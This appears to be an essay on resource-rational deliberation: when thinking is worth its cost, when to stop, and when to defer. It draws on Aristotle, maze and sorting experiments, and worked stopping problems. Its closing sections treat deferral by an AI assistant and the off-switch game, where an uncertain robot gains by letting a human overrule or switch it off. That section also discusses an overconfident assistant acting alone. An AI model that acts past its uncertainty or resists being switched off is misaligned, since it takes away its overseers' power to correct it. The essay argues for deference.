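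Their example has three options, which we restate in money. A friend's start-up is equally likely to lose the engineer £1,500 or gain her £1,500. A fund is equally likely to gain her £250 or £1,750. A savings account will pay an amount she already knows. She can buy a report that reveals exactly how much the start-up will gain or lose her, and a similar report on the fund, for £200 each. The table shows her expected gain from each possible first step, after paying for any reports, if she makes the best choices from then on.

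| Savings account pays | Choose now | Start-up report first | Fund report first |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £1,000 | **£1,050** | £1,012.50 |
| £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,137.50 | **£1,200** |
| £1,500 | **£1,500** | £1,300 | £1,425 |

When the account pays nothing, she would choose the fund, which has an expected gain of £1,000. A report on the fund could not change that choice by itself. Even if its expected gain fell to £250, the fund would still beat both the account and the start-up, whose expected gain is zero. The fund report has some value only because bad news would make it worth buying the start-up report too. The start-up report has an even chance of revealing a gain of £1,500, which is £500 more than she expects from the fund, so it is worth £250 and costs £200.

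When the account pays £1,000, bad news about the fund becomes useful, because she can now put her money in the account instead of settling for £250. The fund is therefore the better one to investigate, although neither the fund nor the start-up has changed. At £1,500, the account is so good that neither report is worth its price. Overall, she should investigate the start-up first if the account pays less than £400, investigate the fund first if it pays between £400 and £1,350, and buy no report if it pays more.

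A fixed score could not produce this reversal. If the start-up scored higher than the fund when the account paid nothing, it would still score higher when the account paid £1,000. So the value of thinking about an option depends on its rivals. Hay and colleagues prove, however, that more thought is worthwhile only if the value of the known alternative lies within a single unbroken range, and that this range, if there is one, includes the expected value of the best of the other options. In the example, the range is everything below £1,350, which includes the fund's £1,000.

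Aristotle said that practical wisdom depends on particulars, and the mathematics supports him here. However carefully worded, a rule such as "always look into risky investments" will be wrong in some cases unless it also mentions the alternatives.

An option's value can also depend on how much the agent will be able to find out later. Sezener and Dayan imagine two rooms, one with two closed boxes and one with five. You choose a room and then take the money from one box in it. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold £100 or nothing. If you have to pick a box blindly, both rooms are worth £50. If you can look inside all the boxes after entering, the room with two is worth £75 and the room with five about £97. An agent that compares broad plans by their average results will therefore undervalue a plan that leaves it more to choose from later. Sezener and Dayan treat these two ways of valuing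 a room as limits, with a plan's value lying between them when the agent will be able to do some more thinking, but not an unlimited amount.

### Choosing what to leave out

The investor had only two reports to choose from, but most situations contain far more detail than anyone could examine. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) ask which details a planner should include in a simplified picture of the task. They call this picture a construal. Someone rearranging a living room might think about how the coffee table will move when she pulls it, but leave out the sofa behind her. Her plan works in her construal, but when she carries it out she backs into the sofa.

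In their theory, which they call value-guided construal, a planner picks a set of details *c* and works out the best plan as if nothing else existed. The planner then carries out that plan, π_c, in the real world, with the sofa in it. The value of the construal is

VOR(*c*) = U(π_c) − |*c*|

U(π_c) is how well the plan actually turns out, and |*c*| is the number of details in the construal. Each step in the mazes loses one point, as does each detail in the construal, so including a wall gains four points overall if it saves five steps. Including a wall in a corner that no sensible route goes near saves no steps and loses a point.

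Ho and colleagues tested this on 161 people, who each steered a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze had seven obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked participants how aware they had been of each one. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula included than of those it left out. In another experiment, 78 people had to remember where obstacles had been. Some of these obstacles were far from the best route but important for finding it, and the formula predicted which ones people would remember.

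The researchers ran two control groups to test whether memory reflected what people happened to look at or what they passed on the way. One group of 88 people saw the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but did an unrelated task. Another group of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. The formula still helped to predict what the planners remembered after the researchers allowed for what both control groups remembered. It also predicted which obstacles people would uncover when they had to use a mouse to see them. The researchers then combined the formula with ten rival predictors, such as distance from the route. On all nine measures, removing the formula caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

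These are strong results about which details people include, but they don't show how people find those details. The researchers' program tried every possible construal and made a plan for each. With seven obstacles there are 128 construals, but with thirty there are more than a billion. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) note the paradox that finding the best simplification takes more work than not simplifying at all, because the planner has to compare a construal with the full situation to know exactly how good it is.

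In their alternative, the planner builds the picture as it plans. It starts with little more than the goal and imagines a route towards it, checking the scene for obstacles before each imagined step. If it finds one, it adds the obstacle to the picture and plans again from there, and it gradually forgets obstacles that no longer matter. On the mazes of Ho and colleagues, the two models predicted people's memory about equally well, but the step-by-step model better predicted which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse. Its correlations with people's behaviour in two such experiments were 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

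Chen and colleagues then designed scenes for which the models made different predictions. Participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing off obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bucket it fell into. Other obstacles had a large effect, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Participants remembered the obstacles that had no effect better, as the step-by-step model predicted (a correlation of 0.84). Value-guided construal predicted the opposite (−0.65).

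So people seem to notice obstacles in the course of events they imagine, even obstacles that turn out not to matter. This departs from the ideal of thinking only about what could change the choice, but it is sensible, since a planner often cannot tell that an obstacle is harmless without imagining encountering it. Unlike the ideal, this procedure is feasible. Its weakness is that it depends on the planner's first idea. If the engineer starts by imagining that she signs the pension papers, she will notice whatever might get in the way of signing, and may never picture the years in which she would have needed the guaranteed income.

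A planner can also save work by choosing a goal before thinking about how to reach it. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, observe that nobody plans the walk to a particular airport terminal before deciding on a trip that goes through it. They split the metalevel decision problem in the same way, so that a computer first looked for a good strategy for choosing a goal and then looked for a good way to plan the path to it. This made much larger problems manageable. People who learned the resulting strategies did better on tasks that required planning up to eight steps ahead, where earlier methods had not helped. The split is easiest when there are few possible goals and the designer can identify them beforehand.

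### Learning which way of thinking suits which problem

Often an agent has to choose a whole method of thinking, such as adding up the pros and cons or going with the most important consideration. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well each method will work from features of the problem that they can see at a glance. The predicted value of a method *s* is

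predicted reward of *s* − γ × predicted time for *s*

where γ is what a unit of the agent's time is worth, judged by how much it has been earning lately. In the simplest version, both predictions are weighted sums of the features. After using a method, the agent compares the result and the time taken with its predictions and adjusts the weights. It also needs to try methods that it knows little about. So before each choice it draws a set of weights at random from those that its experience makes plausible, and uses the method that looks best under that set. A method with an uncertain record sometimes gets a lucky draw, and the agent learns more about it.

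To test the theory, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through the list swapping neighbours, which is quick if the list is short or nearly in order. Merge sort combines small sorted groups into larger ones, and is better for a long list nearly in reverse order. After practising on 11 lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices.

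Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was the better method, but for only 30% of the long, nearly ordered lists and 27% of the short ones, where it was worse. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse, as did the model in about 70% of simulations. Theories in which people learn which method works best on average failed, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. One older theory came closer, at 59%, but only after the researchers had given it categories made for this task.

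The model also reproduced an earlier finding that people who are gambling concentrate on the most likely outcome, instead of weighing them all, when they have little time or when one outcome is much more likely than the others. They did this without feedback during the experiment, so some of their sense of which method to use must have come from elsewhere. Aristotle thought the young lacked experience, and the model gives one precise account of what that experience could teach.

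But the researchers supplied its features. For sorting, these were the list's length and how far out of order it was, which are exactly the features that matter. Nobody has an equally good set of features for deciding whether to report a drunk colleague.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, argue that common reasoning designs for language models skip this step. The models start generating an answer straight away and check it afterwards, without first judging, on this account, how hard the task is or which approach suits it. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models which start with a poor approach lose nearly 20% in accuracy and seldom recover. They propose adding a monitoring stage before the model begins, but report no experiments to show that it works.

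### What comes to mind at all

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition say that a wise person sees what is salient before she deliberates. When the physician meets her colleague in the corridor, she immediately notices his slurred speech and the list of patients waiting for him. She doesn't consider the colour of his tie and then reject it as irrelevant. This ability is the constitutive function in the four-part model of phronesis, and Aristotle also left some matters to perception.

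Value-guided construal looks like a formal account of the same ability. A detail is salient if including it improves the plan by more than the effort of keeping it in mind. This is more definite than "see what matters", and it explains why the same fact can be salient for one purpose and not for another. But the formula is applied to seven obstacles that the researchers have already marked out, just as the sorting model is given two methods and the investor two reports. The physician has no such list, so somebody has to recognise that "his patients are in danger" is a possible description of the scene before any formula can be used to calculate its value.

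This is the problem of relevance. Philosophers also call it the frame problem, after a technical puzzle in early artificial intelligence about how a program can represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. Almost any fact could matter to a decision, but an agent that checks every fact it knows for relevance uses up the time it would have saved by ignoring the irrelevant ones. The paradox that Chen and colleagues describe is a small case of this problem. They reduce the difficulty by having the planner check only what lies just ahead, which works when objects affect each other by touching and the whole scene stays in view. This method would not find a consideration such as a physician's loyalty to a friend, which has no location in a scene. They acknowledge that their scenes were static, that each had only a handful of relevant objects, and that the instructions told people what to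 track.

The same gap exists for options. *The Origins of Options* (Smaldino and Richerson, 2012) observes that most research on decisions has people choose between options the researchers provide. But a person cannot choose an option that never occurs to her, however well she deliberates about the others.

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied how options come to mind. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every dish they had thought of, including those they had immediately rejected, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the situation.

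Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were ones that people liked more than average, but only 49% were better than average for someone with a sore mouth. Of the dishes they chose, 85% were better than average for that situation. So how much people generally liked a dish had the most influence on whether it came to mind, and the situation then determined which one they chose. How often people ate a dish mattered less than how much they liked it.

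People may misremember what they considered, and suitable dishes did come to mind slightly more often than unsuitable ones. But a more controlled experiment found a similar pattern. Participants learned that each month was worth a certain number of points. The researchers then told them that the points no longer mattered and asked them to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. Months that had been worth more still came to mind slightly more often, but a month's points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it after it came to mind.

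For defenders of the resource-rational view, this suggests an answer to the problem of relevance. Bringing options to mind takes very little computation, because the mind has already stored a rough average of how good each option has been in the past. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions. Looking up a stored average took no time, evaluating an action for the present situation took one unit, and carrying out an action took 25. With 1,025 units, the agent could evaluate every action and carry out the best one once, or rely only on stored averages and act 41 times. Unless the stored averages were perfect guides to the present situation, the agent did best by bringing a few promising actions to mind and evaluating only those. The best number was between 2 and 12, depending on how reliable the averages were. People in the experiments typically reported considering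 between two and four options.

Under this account, a person who overlooks most possibilities may be thinking as well as anyone could. The account also fits Aristotle's emphasis on experience, since stored averages improve as they draw on more cases. It allows for exceptions too, because evaluating every action became much more reasonable when there were only 20 and each took a long time to carry out. A decision about a pension is closer to that case than a decision about dinner, because it has few options and lasts for life.

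A defender can also appeal to bounded optimality, which ranks whole programs by their results. A program that fails to think of good options will score badly, so the standard already covers which options come to mind, and nobody needs to supply a list. But it doesn't tell a designer how to make the right options occur to the program. It implies only that the best program would think of them as often as doing so improves its overall results.

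Stored averages give more guidance, but they work best where the present resembles the past. Practical wisdom matters most in unusual situations, such as the first time the physician finds a friend drunk at work, where what has usually gone well may be a poor guide. If keeping quiet has always served her well, it will be among the first options she thinks of. The simulated agent also started with all 1,000 actions in memory, each with a record. An option the physician has to invent, such as offering to take over her friend's patients that morning while he reports himself, has no record of its own to bring it to mind.

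## When should thinking stop?

An agent should stop thinking when no further sequence of computations would, on average, improve its choice enough to justify the time and computing power used. This rule follows from the value of computation, but an agent that applies it to one computation at a time may stop too soon, because often one more computation could not change the choice while two or three more could.

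Suppose a robot has to cross a building. The usual corridor is worth 0.5 for certain. A shortcut is worth 1 if it gets the robot through and 0 otherwise, and the robot starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It can simulate the shortcut as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts 0.01 from its score. Each simulation succeeds at the shortcut's true rate. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the shortcut's expected worth is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 if the first simulation succeeds and 1/3 if it fails.

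The first simulation is clearly worth running. If it succeeds, the robot takes the shortcut, which then has an expected value of 2/3. If it fails, the robot takes the corridor and gets 1/2. The average is 7/12, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) better than choosing now, and running the simulation subtracts only 0.01.

Suppose the first simulation succeeds. If a second one also succeeds, the shortcut's expected worth rises to 3/4 and the robot takes it. If the second one fails, the shortcut's expected worth falls to 1/2, the same as the corridor's, and the robot loses nothing by taking the shortcut anyway. So no result of a second simulation could give the robot a reason to change its choice. A myopic policy, which judges each computation as if it were the last one allowed, stops here.

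But the robot could plan to run a second simulation, and a third only if the second fails. After one success and one failure, a third simulation would either raise the shortcut's expected value to 3/5 or send the robot down the corridor for 1/2. The average is 0.55, a gain of 0.05. The robot has a 1/3 chance of reaching that point, so the plan gains 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.0167. The robot loses 0.01 for the second simulation and, one time in three, another 0.01 for the third, an average of about 0.0133. The gain is larger than the loss, so the robot should run the second simulation.

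### How much thinking can be worthwhile

Hay and colleagues proved several results about the best policy for problems like this one. Their most general result limits how much an agent should think on average. If *N* is the number of computations the best policy performs and *c* is the cost of each,

E[*N*] ≤ value of perfect information / *c*

The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would expect to do if it could learn the true worth of every option for free. If the robot knew the shortcut's success rate, it would take the shortcut when the rate was above 0.5, which happens half the time, and the corridor otherwise. The rate averages 0.75 when it is above 0.5, so the robot's expected value would be 0.625. That is 0.125 more than it expects now, so it should run at most 12.5 simulations on average. This limit holds because an agent can always stop at once, so the best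 policy's expected gain from thinking must at least equal the expected penalty for thinking, and that gain can't exceed the value of perfect information.

They also showed that the myopic policy never continues thinking when the best policy would stop, because the best policy could also run one more computation and then stop. But the myopic policy often stops too early, as it does after the robot's first success.

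There is a case in which the myopic policy is right to stop. If it would stop now and also at every point the agent could still reach, then the best policy stops too. This gives a firm limit for the robot, because each new result moves its estimate less than the one before. When the known option is worth λ, a simulation that follows *n* others gains at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). Once that figure falls to *c*, it can never rise above *c* again, so the best policy never runs more than

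λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3

simulations. With the corridor worth 0.5, this is 0.25/*c* − 3, or 22 at a cost of 0.01. If the corridor were worth 0.9, the limit would be 6.

A programmer who knows that the limit is 22 simulations can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last possible simulation. The table shows this policy for the robot at a cost of 0.01.

| Results so far | Expected worth of shortcut | Gain from one more simulation | Best policy |
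|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.083 | Simulate |
| 1 success | 0.667 | 0 | Simulate |
| 2 successes | 0.750 | 0 | Stop |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.500 | 0.050 | Simulate |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 0.600 | 0 | Simulate |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 0.667 | 0 | Stop |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.500 | 0.036 | Simulate |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.571 | 0 | Stop |

The robot should simulate until either successes or failures lead by two, and stop after the fifth simulation in any case, so the true maximum is well below 22. With this policy, it runs 2.8 simulations on average and scores 0.577 after the deduction for simulating, compared with one simulation and a score of 0.573 under the myopic policy.

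Short-sightedness, then, does very little harm when there are only two options. It did much more harm when Hay and colleagues tested policies on problems with 25 uncertain options. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, and its results stopped improving however small the penalty for each simulation became. Their "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of computations as long as they all concern the same option, did much better.

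### A problem with no upper limit

Hay and colleagues found a case in which an agent can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose the robot knows that the shortcut works either one third or two thirds of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the odds that the shortcut has the better rate are 2^(*s* − *f*) to 1. The odds depend only on the difference between *s* and *f*, so after ten successes and ten failures the robot is as uncertain as it was at the start.

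If each simulation reduces utility by 0.008, slightly less than before, the best policy is to continue until successes or failures lead by two. From a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but the error doesn't affect their argument.) The robot needs 3.6 simulations on average, but about one run in 130 is still tied after twelve, and the number of simulations has no upper limit.

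A robot that is tied after twelve simulations has spent 0.096, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth to it at the start. It should still keep thinking, because it cannot get back what it has spent and it faces the same choice as at the start, when thinking was worthwhile.

The first problem has a limit because a long tie there suggests that the choice hardly matters. The success rate could be anything, so 50 successes and 50 failures suggest that it is close to 0.5, which would make the shortcut and the corridor about equally good. In the second problem the rate is never close to 0.5, so the choice matters as much after a hundred tied results as it did at the start.

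The engineer's choice between printers was like the first problem. After an hour, she had found a good review of one printer for every good review of the other. This was strong evidence that either would do, and so a reason to stop. Her choice of pension could be more like the second problem. If two advisers give equally convincing arguments for opposite choices, one choice may still be thousands of pounds better, so she would have good reason to look for a third opinion.

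### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough. The philosopher Adam Morton applies the same idea to thinking. According to a review of his book *Bounded Thinking* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Morton compares deciding when one has thought enough about a question with deciding when to accept an offer for a house. In both cases a person can set a threshold and stop soon after reaching it.

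For the house, the seller can calculate the threshold. Suppose one offer arrives each week, every amount between £200,000 and £300,000 is equally likely, and each week of waiting costs her £500. She should accept an offer when the expected improvement from waiting for one more equals the cost of the wait. If *t* is how far up the range the threshold lies, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the weekly cost as a fraction of the range, then

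(1 − *t*)²/2 = *c*

Here *c* is 0.005, so *t* is 0.9 and she should take the first offer of at least £290,000. If waiting costs £2,000 a week, the threshold drops to £280,000. Looking one week ahead is enough in this problem. If offers stay open, the best one so far can't fall, so once waiting another week isn't worthwhile, it never will be.

The calculation works only if the seller knows what offers to expect. *Knowing When to Stop* (2009), an introduction to the mathematics of optimal stopping, describes a harder case, in which someone who wants to marry will interview at most 100 candidates in random order. In the usual version, she can only rank each candidate against the earlier ones, she cannot go back to anyone she has turned down, and she wants the best of the hundred. The solution is to turn down the first 37, then accept the next one who is better than all of them. This gives her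 about a 37% chance of success. Because she has no earlier experience to draw on, she needs those 37 interviews to learn what good candidates are like before she can set a sensible threshold.

Thresholds work less well when an agent is refining its opinion of one option. In the robot's table, the shortcut's expected worth is 0.667 both after one success, when the robot should continue, and after three successes and one failure, when it should stop. The robot should also stop after three successes and two failures, when the expected worth is only 0.571. No fixed standard of "good enough" could produce this pattern, because the decision to stop depends on both how good the shortcut looks and how easily further results could overturn the robot's opinion. A satisficer would also need a second threshold for giving up on a shortcut that keeps failing.

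Some philosophers defend satisficing for a different reason. They think a person can reasonably be content with enough even when she could have more without giving anything up. The stopping rule doesn't support this view, because it justifies settling for a good enough option only when finding a better one would take more effort than the improvement is worth.

### Where Aristotle ends deliberation

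In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, deliberation ends when the plan is complete. Aristotle compares deliberating to analysing a geometrical construction, where someone starts from the finished figure and works backwards until she reaches a line she already knows how to draw. The last step she finds is the first she carries out. A doctor, for example, takes it for granted that he should heal the patient and asks what would bring that about, then what would bring about that, until he reaches something he can do now or meets an impossibility, such as needing money he cannot get.

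Under the stopping rule, too, the doctor should give up on an impossible treatment, because further thought about it cannot change what he does. Deliberating about the facts that Aristotle leaves to perception would also rarely be worthwhile, because a glance takes little effort and is usually right.

But under the formal rule, a complete plan is neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping. The engineer had a complete plan after ten minutes, since she could sign the papers herself, yet more thought was still worthwhile. It may also be better to act on half a plan and think again later. Aristotle's account allows for more thought in one case: when several means would achieve an end, people consider which would achieve it most easily and best. He doesn't say how long they should spend comparing, and the formal rule is most useful for deciding that.

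Aristotle's condition that good deliberation should take the right amount of time also needs a standard for how much time is right. Curzer (2024), in *Difficult Virtues*, proposes that good timing is a virtue in its own right and links it to some surprising functions of practical reason. Virtue ethicists have paid it almost no attention, but Curzer argues that it has the usual features of an Aristotelian virtue. One of these is that it fits the doctrine of the mean, which places each virtue between a fault of excess and a fault of deficiency. For timing, these faults are presumably acting too late and acting too soon.

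If that is right, the stopping theorems describe part of the virtue with unusual precision. They locate the mean for a given problem and show that it shifts with the stakes and the cost of delay, as Aristotle's mean shifts with the person and the circumstances. But they cover timing only when an action has to wait for thought. Someone who has decided how to break bad news to a friend still has to choose the moment, and she may need tact more than further computation.

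The philosopher Elliot Porter's example of Hamlet suggests that slowness is a separate fault. Hamlet did what he had most reason to do, but too slowly and pensively. If he had sided with his uncle, he would have deserved a different criticism. A theory that scores only the final choice would miss the slowness. The value of computation includes it by subtracting a penalty for the time Hamlet took, but combines the delay and the quality of the choice into one number. A quick, slightly worse act can therefore get the same score as a slow, slightly better one, even though people would criticise them for different things.

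### What thinking costs

So far each computation has carried a fixed penalty, which Hay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It works well enough for the running time of a computer program, but the harm from delay is rarely the same from one minute to the next. If the pension offer lapses at midnight, a minute of thought at nine o'clock takes a minute of the engineer's evening, but thinking through the last minute before the deadline could make her lose the offer.

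An opportunity can make a decision as urgent as a danger can. Porter's examples are a dream job advertised only briefly and an artist's idea that will fade unless she gets it down. In both cases, someone who thinks for too long loses the opportunity, although nothing bad happens to her while she thinks.

Thinking about one thing also uses time that the agent could have spent thinking about another. Hay and colleagues let their Go program save unused simulations for later moves, so running a simulation now meant giving up whatever it would have been worth later in the game. They doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately, so they tried a range of fixed values and kept one that won a lot of games. With 10,000 simulations available per move, their program beat the standard one in 64% of games.

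How much a mobile robot loses by taking time to think can depend on where it is. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, simulated a robot that absorbs radiation both while planning and while moving across a radioactive area. They observe that designers usually give such robots a fixed planning time. An underwater vehicle may instead drift in the current while it plans, and if it relies on a remote server, it may be able to plan only at the surface.

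Budd and colleagues trained a controller on 10,000 random maps to decide when the robot should plan and when it should move, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. On one test map, the robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation and planned there for longer. It then planned only once more in a journey of about 80 steps. The researchers measured each controller's excess cost, which is how much its cost exceeded that of a perfect route with no planning cost. A myopic controller had 2.4 times the excess cost of theirs. It accounted for the cost of planning at its current location, but not for the lower cost of planning it could soon do elsewhere. A controller that did all its planning before setting off had 2.9 times the excess cost of theirs.

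In a second task, a vehicle raced to either of two finish lines, and an obstacle might be blocking the nearer one. The best approach was to make a rough plan, drive to where the obstacle might be, and work out the longer route in detail only if the way was blocked. On this task, the myopic controller's excess cost was 37% higher than the trained controller's. Both results come from simulations designed to reward good timing, with training maps of the same kind as the test maps. They do show, though, that stopping need not be final, since an agent can often stop thinking, act to find out more, and then resume.

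Deciding when to stop thinking is much harder if the action cannot be undone. In the earlier example, a second reading of the pension papers was worth £100 a year to the engineer, or £2,500 over 25 years of retirement. If she could reverse the exchange after a year, she could sign now and do the reading later, and reading first would save her only about £100. Irreversibility therefore raises the value of thinking before an act. It can also make thinking riskier, since an offer that lapses may never return. When both the act and the delay are irreversible, she has to compare what she could lose by signing too soon with what she could lose by waiting, because the advice to be careful with permanent decisions applies to both.

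Small delays are also easy to ignore one at a time. In *Rational Powers in Action V*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum considers someone writing a novel. She could take any one day off and still finish it, so no single day off is a mistake, but if she reasons this way every day, she never writes the novel. Tenenbaum calls the ability to avoid this trap the virtue of practical judgment. Someone gathering information before a decision can put it off for too long in the same way, because one more day of research never seems to matter. The myopic policy makes the opposite error, stopping too soon because it considers the benefit of only one computation at a time. The remedy for both errors is to judge a whole policy, such as "decide by Friday", by its overall results.

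### Who sets the price

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed in the 1960s that standard decision theory ignores the effort of thinking. His example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, is a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things she already knows, so to comply fully with the theory she would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

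The theory's advice depends largely on the penalty set for thinking. With a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, the formula allows the robot at most 22 simulations. At 0.001 the limit is 247, and at 0.1 the robot shouldn't simulate at all, because even the first simulation gains only 0.083. The theorems don't determine which penalty is correct. In the radioactive area, physics determined how much radiation the robot absorbed, but the researchers decided to count radiation as the penalty. For the Go program, they could choose the penalty by playing thousands of games and seeing which value won the most. The engineer can't do this because she has only one pension.

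People may also misjudge how much of their limited mental resources their thinking uses. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Morton believes that common sense gives us only a sketchy and misleading picture of these resources. An hour spent on printers may feel effortless to the engineer but leave her too tired to read a contract.

Deciding when to stop is harder when an agent thinks on someone else's behalf. If the engineer hands the pension decision to a reasoning model, the company that runs the model pays for the tokens, while she waits for the answer and lives with the result. A company that penalises long answers during training is in effect deciding for her how much benefit would justify more thinking. If it considers only its electricity bill, it may set a penalty per token that is sensible for the printer but far too high for the pension, because the same penalty applies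 however much she stands to lose.

A person who decides for herself how to value her thinking time can still value it badly. Suppose the engineer enjoys comparing printers so much that she would pay to do it. The formula then counts her three hours as a benefit and gives her no reason to stop. That seems right on a free evening. If she also has to decide about her pension that evening, it is right only if she has counted what the pension will lose by the delay. The formula depends on her knowing that a secure old age is worth more than the pleasure of comparing printers.

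## When should an agent defer to someone else?

An agent that is unsure of its answer can act on it, think for longer or ask someone else. Asking resembles a computation, since it takes time and may change the choice, but the other person does most of the thinking. The agent should ask when the reply is likely to improve the decision by more than the delay and bother of asking.

Suppose the engineer uses an AI assistant to fill in financial forms. A right answer on a form is worth 1 and a wrong one −*k*. The assistant can ask her brother, the pensions adviser, who is right 98% of the time, but each question to him costs 0.2. If the assistant's own answer is right with probability *p*, its two options are worth

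acting alone: *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

asking: 0.98 − 0.02*k* − 0.2

Acting alone is better only when

*p* > 0.98 − 0.2/(1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *k* is 1 and the assistant should act alone only above 88% confidence. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 96%. At 90% confidence, the assistant should therefore fill in the form itself in the first case and ask in the second.

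The threshold stays below 98% however high the stakes are, because the brother makes mistakes too. An assistant that is right 99% of the time would gain nothing by replacing its answers with his, though it might still gain from hearing his reasons. The assistant can also leave a form blank, which is worth 0. When *k* is above 39, asking is worth less than 0, so the assistant should leave the form blank unless its confidence in its answer is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is at least 97.5%.

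The assistant could also think for longer before deciding whether to ask. Suppose *k* is 9 and the assistant is 85% confident, so that acting now is worth −0.5 and asking is worth 0.6. Checking its work would subtract 0.1 from the value of the result, with a 75% chance of making it certain and a 25% chance of lowering its confidence to 40%, in which case it would ask. Checking first is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so the assistant should check. But if checking could only move its confidence to 80% or 90%, it would ask either way, so it should ask at once.

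### When the agent misjudges itself or its adviser

The rule depends on the assistant's confidence, so it fails if that confidence is wrong. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and likewise at every other level. Suppose the assistant reports 97% confidence on forms that it gets right only 85% of the time. It will then act alone whether *k* is 1 or 9. It will average 0.70 instead of the 0.76 it would get by asking when *k* is 1, and −0.5 instead of 0.6 when *k* is 9.

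Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence here. If the assistant reports 90% confidence on forms it gets right 98% of the time, it asks needlessly when *k* is 9, but loses only the 0.2 penalty for asking. This is a reason to lean towards asking when errors are serious, although people who get many needless questions may stop reading them carefully.

The adviser's 98% can also mislead, because it is an average, and the forms that puzzle the assistant may puzzle him too. If he is right about only 90% of the forms it refers to him, asking is worth −0.2 when *k* is 9, and the assistant would do better to leave them blank.

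Machine learning researchers studied the agent's confidence long before they studied the adviser's. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. In Chow's 1970 version of the result, which Moon (2026) cites in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a rejection. The method later became known as selective prediction. Researchers judge a program that uses it by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases.

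A program that reads 100 characters and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10%. If it refuses the 20 it is least sure of, and these include 8 of its errors, the error rate on the remaining 80 falls to 2 in 80, or 2.5%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, refusing 20 will on average leave the rate at 10%.

Selective prediction does not consider who deals with the refused cases. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer. The program trains on the human expert's past decisions as well as the right answers, so it can learn where the expert is weak. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a training method that, with enough data, leads to the best rule when asking the expert carries no penalty. Under that rule, the program hands over a case whenever the expert is more likely than the program to get that case right.

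With a charge *d* for asking and an adviser whose accuracy on this kind of question is *q*, the assistant should ask when its confidence is below *q* − *d*/(1 + *k*). Suppose the brother is right about 99% of pension questions but only 60% of printer questions, and *d* is 0.2. If *k* is 9 for the pension, the threshold is 97%, so the assistant should ask him at 95% confidence. If *k* is 1 for the printer, the threshold is 50%, so it should choose by itself at 55% confidence. Estimating *q* takes records of how the adviser did on many similar cases, which most people don't have.

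### Letting people decide what they want

The brother knows more about pensions than the assistant does. The engineer may know less about them than the assistant, but she knows more about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why an agent trying to serve someone has a reason to let that person overrule it.

In the off-switch game, a robot wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can take the action it is considering without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

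Suppose the assistant could sign the pension exchange on the engineer's behalf. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the exchange is worth 4 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −6, because she may dread poverty more than she has revealed. Signing at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the exchange and waits, she will agree in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. This is 1.8 more than signing at once, because her refusal would prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

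Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Her choice gives the robot information about what she wants without any drawback, and such information cannot make a rational decision worse on average. The argument depends on the robot treating her choice as evidence. If it treated her use of the off switch as random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other options.

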